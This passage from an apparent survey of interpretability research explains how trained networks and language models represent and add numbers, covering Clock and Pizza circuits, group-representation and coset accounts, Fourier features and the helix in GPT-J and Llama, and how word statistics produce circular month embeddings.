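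A network trained for comparison had no attention. It received the two embeddings side by side and could treat them differently. Its phases were not equal, and the points spread over a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four coordinates to describe instead of two. Adding the coordinates of $a$ to those of $b$ flattens this torus into the disc.

The evidence supports the claim that networks with ordinary attention rely on midpoints much more than the Clock description implies. It does not support the stronger conclusion of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally. Some neurons in these networks also receive a wave in $a+b$, which requires multiplication before the neurons, and Nanda and colleagues had found two attention heads that multiply waves. Gradient similarity differed considerably between networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary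 attention, although some networks overlapped. The two designs therefore produce networks that differ in degree, and "Clock" and "Pizza" name the two ends of the range.

A network from the previous section shows how the same calculation can look like two different ones. In He and colleagues' idealized network of squaring neurons, which has false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, each frequency contributes

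$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos(w(a+b-c))=\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

The left side is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. The right side is a Clock logit plus two false peaks. The two sides are equal for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, so no experiment could support one over the other.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, a number's remainders when divided by those factors determine its remainder when divided by the modulus. For example, suppose the modulus is $91=7\times13$, and a sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10,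 17, 24 and nine more numbers below 91. The second allows 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists, so the sum is 10 modulo 91.

Waves can do the same job. A wave with frequency 13 over 91 numbers has period 7, and we can choose its phase so that it peaks at every number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. A wave with frequency 7 can peak at every number that leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13. The sum of the two waves is 2 at 10 and lower at every other number. The next highest value is 1.89, at 24 and 87.

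Each list is a coset, which for modular addition means the set of all numbers with a given remainder for some divisor of the modulus. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no useful divisors, but networks learn it anyway. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. They compare two neurons with frequency 11:

- With modulus 66, the wave has period 6. It is positive on the numbers with remainder 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and has exactly the same value on all numbers with the same remainder.
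- With modulus 67, no two numbers share an angle on the circle, but adding 6 changes the angle by only 1/67 of a turn. The values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are therefore nearly the same, and they fall slowly as we take more steps of 6.

An approximate coset is a run of numbers reached by such steps. The neuron with modulus 67 is positive on a run of 33 numbers, from 16 steps below 0 to 16 steps above it.

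The approximate version of the algorithm combines several frequencies, each of which favours a different set of candidates around the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues proved how many are enough. Suppose that a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and adds their waves with equal weight, so that the correct answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ if

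$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and ten for a modulus of $113^2=12{,}769$. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This is a guarantee for random frequencies, and a trained network can do better with fewer. The five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues give a margin of 48% if they have equal weight.

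Trained networks follow the same trend. McCracken and colleagues varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude, and logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of learned frequencies in networks with either type of attention and in networks without attention. Their results are also relevant to why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses far fewer frequencies than theory predicts. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn nearly all the frequencies, but adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

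McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn exact cosets whenever the modulus has divisors. With modulus 66, the networks were more likely to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, but they often learned only one of these alongside several others, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency looked alike. The theorem about approximate cosets is consistent with this result, but its definition is very broad. An approximate coset can have any length, so any neuron that follows a single wave activates on one. The description is correct for Clocks and Pizzas because both use waves, but it doesn't predict whether the logits depend on $a-b$.

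The analogy with remainders is also loose for a prime modulus. Knowing a number's remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 equally good candidates below 91, so a second remainder is needed to choose among them. With a prime modulus, a single wave already distinguishes the correct answer from every other candidate, and additional waves only widen its margin over them.

### Groups, representations and cosets

Modular addition is the simplest of a family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must satisfy three conditions: changing how a longer combination is grouped doesn't change the result, combining any element with the identity leaves it unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113.

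The permutations of three objects also form a group, with six elements: the identity, three swaps and two rotations that move all three objects. We write $ab$ for doing $b$ first and then $a$. The order matters, unlike in addition. If $a$ swaps 1 with 2 and $b$ swaps 2 with 3, then $ab$ sends 1 to 2, but $ba$ sends 1 to 3.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. If we label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, each of the six permutations of the labels is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2 by 2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning we can't split it into smaller ones, because no line through the centre stays in place under all six matrices. The group has two other irreducible representations, which use single numbers instead of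 matrices. One assigns 1 to every permutation, and the other, called the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to those made from an odd number.

Cosets divide a group into parts of equal size. We build them from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, in the group of six permutations of 1, 2 and 3, the two that leave 3 in place form a subgroup: the identity and the swap of 1 with 2. If we apply either of these and then a fixed permutation, 3 ends up in the same place. The six permutations therefore fall into three cosets of two, according to where they send 3. If we apply the fixed permutation first, each coset instead contains the permutations that send the same object to place 3.

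Irreducible representations correspond to frequencies, and cosets generalize remainders. For addition modulo 113, the irreducible representation with frequency $k$ assigns to each number $n$ the 2 by 2 matrix that rotates the plane by $2\pi kn/113$. A researcher who finds waves in a modular addition network can therefore generalize them to other groups using irreducible representations or cosets, and these two approaches led to a dispute.

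### Do the networks multiply matrices or compare cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the network has 120 logits. They proposed that the network embeds $a$ and $b$ as matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the logit

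$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Among these matrices, the identity has the largest trace, so the logit is largest when $c=ab$. For the rotation matrices of modular addition, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which makes the Clock a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the embeddings consisted almost entirely of entries from two representations, the sign and a set of 4 by 4 matrices called the standard representation. The traces for these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The researchers could also reconstruct the 4 by 4 matrices for $ab$ almost perfectly from the neurons' activations. Removing that part of the activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random, while removing the parts that concerned only $a$ or only $b$ made no difference.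 The researchers did not work out how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and described the same kind of network without matrices. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they computed the parts of its input that come from $a$ and from $b$, then searched for a subgroup such that these values are nearly constant within each coset. For over 99% of the neurons, grouping the permutations by coset reduced the variance, usually to almost zero.

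A typical neuron tests whether $ab$ sends some object to some place, for instance 1 to 5. The permutation $b$ sends 1 to a place $m$, and $a$ moves the object at some place $m'$ to 5, so $ab$ sends 1 to 5 exactly when $m=m'$. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the part of the neuron that depends on $a$ takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five possible values of $m'$, each of which corresponds to a coset. The part that depends on $b$ takes the same values with the opposite sign for the five values of $m$, so the two parts cancel when $m=m'$. In the other 20 cases, the sum is positive in ten, where the neuron fires, and negative in ten, which a partner with reversed signs can cover. If either neuron fires, $ab$ does not send 1 to 5. The results of such tests for all 25 combinations of an object and a place identify the permutation.

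Stander and colleagues wrote that they could find no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the single numbers of the sign. This sounds like a flat contradiction, but the logits can't settle it, as the example with three objects shows. Consider how a candidate $c$ compares with the correct answer $ab$:

| How $c$ differs from $ab$ | Objects that both send to the same place | Trace for the triangle matrices |
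|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 2 |
| By a swap | 1 | 0 |
| By a rotation of all three | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always the number of matches minus 1, and the same is true of the standard representation for five objects. Subtracting 1 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network that adds up traces makes the same predictions as one that counts matches. Stander and colleagues proved a more general connection between traces and the number of shared cosets.

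They also intervened on the networks. Swapping the embeddings for $a$ and $b$ reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced it to zero, but reversing both did not lower it, because the values still cancelled. When they replaced the neurons' function with the absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect every mismatch, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. These results fit the coset account well, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports results in the same direction from the same interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe.

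### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure in these networks that explains both observations. A network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices of a representation only rearrange them. The corners of the triangle are such a set, because every rotation or reflection of the triangle moves corners to corners. Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, in those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. For all 120 permutations of five objects, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices also only rearrange.

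Let $v_1, v_2,\dots$ be the vectors and $u$ a fixed direction. There is one neuron for each pair $(i,j)$, and its activation is

$$h_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ v_i^{\top}\rho(a)\,u-u^{\top}\rho(b)\,v_j\big).$$

The neuron's output weight for the candidate $c$ is $-v_i^{\top}\rho(c)\,v_j$. The term $u^{\top}\rho(b)v_j$ is the position along $u$ of the corner to which $b$ sends corner $j$. The other term is the position of the corner that $a$ sends to $i$. If these are the same corner, the terms cancel, and $ab$ sends $j$ to $i$. If the neuron fires, it counts most heavily against the candidates that send $j$ to $i$.

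In the triangle, we can choose $u$ parallel to one side and scale it so that corners 1, 2 and 3 have positions 1, 0 and −1. If the corner vectors have length 1, the nine neurons together give the correct answer a logit of 2, two wrong answers 0.5 and the other three −1, whichever permutations we combine. The traces explain 80% of the variance in these logits, so this circuit would produce a partial match like the one Chughtai and colleagues found.

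The coset account does not specify the values assigned to the cosets, while Wu and colleagues derive them from positions along a line. The five vectors add up to zero, so their positions do too, as in the example with 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Adding 3 to all five values would give a function that is still constant on the same cosets but cannot be built from a single irreducible representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have the form they describe exactly when the weights satisfy both earlier descriptions, being constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation.

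Their account also explains a result that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. For permutations of five objects, networks learn the standard representation much more often than another representation that also uses 4 by 4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members and requires 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has 10 members and requires 100. Across all the representations, networks learned those with smaller sets more often.

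However, this account is incomplete. Wu and colleagues checked it by trying to prove that each network must be accurate, a method described in a later section, and say that they understand only about half of the networks they trained. Some of the others used a direction $u$ that varied between neurons, and some lacked neurons for certain pairs. Both earlier descriptions are less specific but were still correct for all of the networks.

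### What training guarantees

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies a two-layer network with squaring neurons that starts from random weights and trains on a group's complete table of combinations. It proves for every finite group that, while the logits are small, training almost surely drives each neuron toward a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if the representation is complex). It also proves that the matrix of coefficients with which a neuron combines the representation's entries approaches rank one, so two vectors are enough to specify it. In modular addition, this reduces to one frequency per neuron with matching phases.

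This agrees with the form that Wu and colleagues found, since $v_i^{\top}\rho(a)u$ contains only two vectors, $v_i$ and $u$. But the theorem doesn't require $v_i$ to belong to a small set that the group permutes. For most choices of $v_i$, the neuron would give every permutation a different value, so it wouldn't be constant on cosets. The proof therefore supports the description in terms of representations but doesn't explain the cosets. The cosets may depend on the type of neuron, since the networks in the dispute replaced negative values with zero instead of squaring.

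The proof also shows that for groups in which order doesn't matter, every representation except the trivial one is equally likely to become dominant in a given neuron. Networks trained on permutations clearly learn some representations more often than others, so a full theory would have to include something like the factor Wu and colleagues identified, the number of neurons each representation requires.

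### Facts and levels of description

Two descriptions disagree about a fact if they predict different results for some measurement. By this test, Zhong and colleagues made a factual discovery, because the logits of a network with fixed attention depend on $a-b$, and under the Clock formula they would not. Whether a network with ordinary attention adds the angles before the signal reaches its neurons is also a factual question, and the answer is mostly no.

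McCracken and colleagues make a different kind of proposal, citing the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and how it implements that algorithm. Their approximate theorem is a more general description than either the Clock or the Pizza, so all three can be correct for one network. But the theorem leaves out the details on which the Clock and the Pizza differ, so it can't replace the measurements that distinguish them.

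The dispute over permutations was partly about words. Chughtai and colleagues found the entries of matrices in the embeddings. Stander and colleagues found that the weights concentrate on the same representations, but did not regard this as a stored table of matrices. Both groups described the weights correctly. The factual question was how the neurons get from $a$ and $b$ to $ab$. In the networks that Wu and colleagues can explain, each neuron compares two positions along a line. No neuron multiplies two matrices, and the matrix for $ab$ can be read only from many neurons together.

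The choice of description also affects whether two networks count as having learned the same thing. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and found representations in all of them, but networks trained on the same group learned different representations from different random starts. They concluded that networks share a family of solutions but don't all learn the same one. Stander and colleagues mention a subgroup of ten permutations, the symmetries of a pentagon, whose cosets appeared with one representation in some runs and another in others. The circuits in those runs count as two different circuits if classified by representation, but as the same circuit if classified by coset.

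## How do language models represent numbers?

Language models' representations of numbers contain waves, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around. Most numbers in the text they process are also in dates, prices and page references, where there is nothing to add. Circles are a more expected representation in networks trained only on modular addition, because that task does wrap around.

### Waves of period 2, 5 and 10

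In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for waves in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model from OpenAI. They trained it further on addition questions with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen questions right. Then they applied the model's output weights to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the correct sum.

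Some layers raise the logits of all numbers near the correct sum, while others raise the logits of every number, near or far, that has the same remainder as the sum when divided by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, the neurons in layer 33 raise the logits of all even numbers, because 108 is even. In the Fourier transform of the logits, these remainder patterns appear as spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 also repeats every five steps, so it is an overtone of the wave of period 5. The Fourier transform of the number embeddings has spikes at the same periods.

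Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention heads, the neurons or both and measured the model's accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention heads | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (period above 10.4) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (period 10.4 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves from the neurons, the model still got the last digit right but missed the sum by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves from the attention heads, its errors were smaller than 6. The long waves therefore supply the rough size of the answer, and the short ones supply the last digit. The division between heads and neurons is less clear. Removing the short waves from the neurons alone lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but removing them from the neurons as well as the heads lowered it by 51 points more than removing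 them from the heads alone, so the neurons must partly make up for short waves missing from the heads. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit.

GPT-J and Phi-2 also had the waves when the prompt included four worked examples, even though neither had extra training on addition. That training could still have created the waves in GPT-2-XL. Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it answered only 54% of unseen questions correctly. When they used the pre-trained model's embeddings and held them fixed, it answered 100% correctly. Those embeddings also contain other information about numbers, so this result doesn't isolate what the waves contribute.

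### A circle for each digit

When GPT-J added two numbers incorrectly, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports the same tendency in Llama 3 8B when it added seven numbers. Most of the errors were multiples of 10 or 100, as if the model had got one digit wrong. If the model stored only the size of each number, its errors should usually be small.

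Levy and Geva trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle, with the ten digits 36° apart. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases stayed below 20%, though base 5 did better. Probes that placed the whole number, up to 2,000, on a single circle were right less than 1% of the time. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a digit-by-digit representation is unsurprising there, but Llama's tokenizer treats any number up to 999 as one token.

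The digits were much harder to change than to read. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which changes it by 5. For example, flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, and came close about half the time. This is far better than the 0.1% expected by chance, but the low success rate suggests that the model also gets the number from somewhere else.

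A plain wave can also make the probes succeed, so their success doesn't show that the model stores digits as separate items. A wave with period 100 advances 3.6° each time the number increases by 1, so the numbers 30 to 39 run from 108° to 140.4°. The tens digit 3 belongs at 108°. If a probe rotates every angle back by 16.2°, each number lands within 16.2° of its tens digit, and rounding to the nearest digit always gives the right answer.

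### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the answers right. For a number $a$, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the residual stream at its token as

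$$h(a)=a\,c+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,u_T+\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,v_T\right),$$

where $c$, $u_T$ and $v_T$ are fixed lists of numbers that they found by regression. With a single circle, this is an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring: as $a$ increases, the point goes round while moving steadily along. With several circles sharing one line, it is a generalized helix. The formula has nine terms, but the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of them matter. The circle of period 2 is just a pair of opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

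The evidence is stronger for some parts of this description than for others. In GPT-J, the first principal component rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. The Fourier transform has clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spike at 2 appears with 360 numbers but not with 361, probably because the Fourier transform of an odd-length list has no component with a period of exactly 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. This wave completes only one cycle from 0 to 99, so the data can't show that it repeats. The first principal component also jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

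To check that the curve is smooth, they fitted the circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, then projected the missing numbers onto it. These landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

The straight line may help explain why Levy and Geva's flips so often failed. Moving a number to the opposite side of a circle leaves its position on the line unchanged, so later layers receive conflicting information about its size.

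### 37 + 25 on four circles

To add two numbers on a helix, a model can add their angles on each circle and their positions on the line. On the circle of period 10, adding 1 to a number moves it 36°. The number 37 is at 37 × 36° = 1,332°, or 252° after three full turns. The number 25 is at 900°, or 180° after two full turns. Adding 252° and 180° gives 432°, or 72° after one full turn. Since 72 is 2 × 36, the last digit of the sum is 2. The other circles work the same way.

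| Part of the helix | 37 | 25 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | It ends in 62 |
| Line | 37 | 25 | 62 | It is about 62 |

The circle of period 100 and a rough idea of size would be enough to identify 62 only if precision were perfect, because 61 and 63 are just 3.6° away on that circle. The other circles widen the gap, as in modular addition. If we score each candidate by adding up the cosines of its angle from 62 on the four circles, 62 gets 4 and its two neighbours get 1.12 each. The candidates 52 and 72 get 3.81, because they match 62 on every circle except the one of period 100. The line is still needed to distinguish 62 from 162, which match on all four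 circles.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. When it answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that it was failing to carry. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They think the mistakes happen when the model turns its representation of the sum into logits. The logits have a strong wave of period 10 and slope downward overall, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

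A straight line doesn't locate numbers precisely enough to account for GPT-J's accuracy at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but for the numbers 0 to 99, that still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. When they added numbers by their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%.

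### Testing the helix

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its values into the models' activations on other problems. For 37 + 25, they might run GPT-J on 50 + 25, replace its activations at the token 50 with the helix values for 37, and measure how much the logit for 62 rises. They compared this with patching in the full activations for 37, their first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer for each method.

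| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $b$ to $a$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| Subtract 23 from $a$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Divide $a$ by 5 and round down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Multiply $a$ by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Find $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
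| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 73% for the principal components. The principal components capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can, so the helix must capture less of the variation but more of what the model uses to add. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream also did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

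On three of the six tasks, however, the helix does worse than the principal components. One of these tasks is solving $x-a=0$, where the model only has to repeat the number it has just read. The model's representation of numbers must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in four steps:

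1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, build the helix for $a+b$.
4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn this helix into logits.

A small part of the network does most of the addition. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gives 84% of the effect of patching them all. Of these 20, eleven mainly copy the helices for $a$ and $b$, and five mainly pass the helix for $a+b$ to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. About 1% of the neurons are enough for the model to solve 80% of the problems when the rest are fixed at their average activity. The inputs to these neurons are close to sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ with the helix's four periods. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves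 preserves roughly 75% of the performance.

The third step is the least certain. The helix for $a+b$ is clearly present at the last token, where at some layers its nine terms work better than 27 principal components. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that produces it. They suspect that the neurons use the angle-addition identities, and they call the whole procedure the Clock algorithm. However, the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in $a+b$, so we can't tell from these final waves alone which method the neurons used.

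The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well. Patching in the helix for $a$ works in that model, but patching in the helix for $a+b$ has a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its neurons have a more complicated design. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), discussed in a later section, reports that Llama also uses base-10 addition for questions about cyclic concepts.

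### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest logit because many of these neurons raise it.

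Nikankin and colleagues' main evidence is that simple rules describe most of the important neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers are enough for accurate arithmetic, and 91% of these fit at least one rule. They also switched off neurons whose rules matched a particular problem, which reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not match. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

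They also compared problems the model got right with problems it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, but these neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

Many of the heuristics are compatible with the helix. They concern remainders or ranges, and a neuron that reads a helix can follow either kind of rule. As shown in the first section, a remainder rule can be built from one wave and one threshold. A range rule only needs a longer wave. For example, a wave of period 100 with a peak at 165 stays above 0.58 from 150 to 180, and also from 50 to 80. Adding the helix's straight-line component can suppress the lower range. A researcher would then find a rule about results between 150 and 180 by plotting the neuron's activations, and a helix by fitting waves to its input. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features,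 but consider them only part of the mechanism.

The two accounts also describe similar roles for neurons. Nikankin and colleagues find that some neurons respond to one of the two numbers and prepare information for later layers, while others respond to both and raise the logits of possible answers. In GPT-J, neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices for $a$ and $b$, while those in layers 19 to 27 mainly read the helix for $a+b$ and affect the logits.

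Researchers still disagree about whether the model first assembles one representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. In the helix account, it does, whereas in the heuristics account the neurons' separate contributions are combined only in the logits. The patching results favour the helix account in GPT-J and are less clear in Llama. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a true algorithm would not make mistakes, but an algorithm that runs on noisy circular representations would also make them, so imperfect accuracy doesn't show which account is right. A model could also use both methods. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that general principles and shallow heuristics often coexist in one model, and that we should ask which of them handles a given task.

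*Modular Arithmetic* supports something in between, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, the researchers had Llama 3 8B solve 347 + 231 = 578, but gave its units neurons the activity they had during 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, with only the last digit taken from the second sum. Across 200 such pairs, the swap produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-weight version of the model. This is more organized than a loose collection of rules, but none of these problems involved carrying, which makes the digits depend on each other. The groups are also large, including about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average.

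### Longer numbers and larger models

Most of these experiments use numbers that fit in one token. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested longer ones with a probe built from sine waves. In ordinary sentences, the last token of a long number also contained information about the earlier tokens. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, the probe read the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (about a billion and up) and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

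They also tried to correct wrong answers in multiplication and division by pushing the model's activations toward the wave pattern for the right answer. This fixed up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, depending on the layer and settings. Because they had to supply the right answer, the experiment shows that later layers respond to the pattern, but not that cleaner waves would make a model better at arithmetic.

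Fu and colleagues probed numbers up to 999,999 in seven models and could read the remainder modulo 10 almost perfectly from the last token's activations. This is a weak test of whether a model combines tokens, because the remainder depends only on the last digit, which is always in the last token. The probes did no better than chance on the remainder modulo 7, which depends on every digit. But they succeeded on the remainder modulo 10,000, which usually requires at least one digit from an earlier token.

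A model also has to keep track of carries when the sum has several digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes models that add several long numbers and write the sum from left to right. Their activations gather around ten points, one for each possible next digit. Around each point, the activations split into strands according to the carry from the column to the right. Errors are frequent when activations fall between one digit's region and the next.

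Carrying is also a problem for much more capable models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested three leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all of them did poorly on sums of very long numbers. In between 63% and 92% of their errors, the model had either shifted one number out of line with the other or got a borderline carry wrong, for instance by carrying when a column added up to 9. The borderline errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong 1% of the time, it gets a sum with 20 of them right only 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). We would expect borderline errors from a model that represents the size of each column's sum only approximately, but the study did not examine the models' activations, only their answers.

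In larger models with public weights, researchers have mostly examined the embeddings. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe based on sine waves can identify numbers from their embeddings almost perfectly in several models, but that OLMo 2 32B doesn't follow the pattern. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. Their linear probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 scored above 98 out of 100 in every model. For remainders modulo 7, the probes scored at or near chance in the seven smaller models but 84 in DeepSeek-V3, where they also scored 92 for remainders modulo 9. A linear probe couldn't read remainders modulo 7 or 9 from a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a model of this size would need a longer list of periods.

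## Why do so many models develop the same periodic patterns?

Different organizations trained GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3 on different text, yet all three represent numbers with waves of period 2, 5 and 10. Štefánik and colleagues found that the wave patterns of different model families are almost equivalent, and that one family's number representations can replace another's in a wide range of experiments. Language models also tend to place the months on a circle. These models differ in design and size but all learned from text written by people, so that text is the obvious place to look for a common cause.

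### From word counts to a circle of months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate probabilities. The excess over chance is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

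$M_{ij}$ is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Word2vec, an older method for making word embeddings, learns from these counts alone. According to earlier work led by Karkada, its training in effect adjusts the embeddings until the dot product of two words' embeddings (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) is roughly $M_{ij}$. The table $M$ therefore determines how the embeddings are arranged.

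Suppose the table's entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so the entry for January and February is the same as the entry for November and December. Then moving every month along by one leaves the table unchanged. By the argument about shifts in the first section, multiplying the table by a wave therefore gives the same wave times a fixed factor.

We can check this on an invented table. Let the entry be 1 for a month with itself and 0.5 for neighbouring months, and let it halve with each further month of separation, down to 1/64 at six months. Number the months from January = 0 and take the wave $\cos(30°m)$, which completes one cycle a year. For January, the table multiplied by the wave gives

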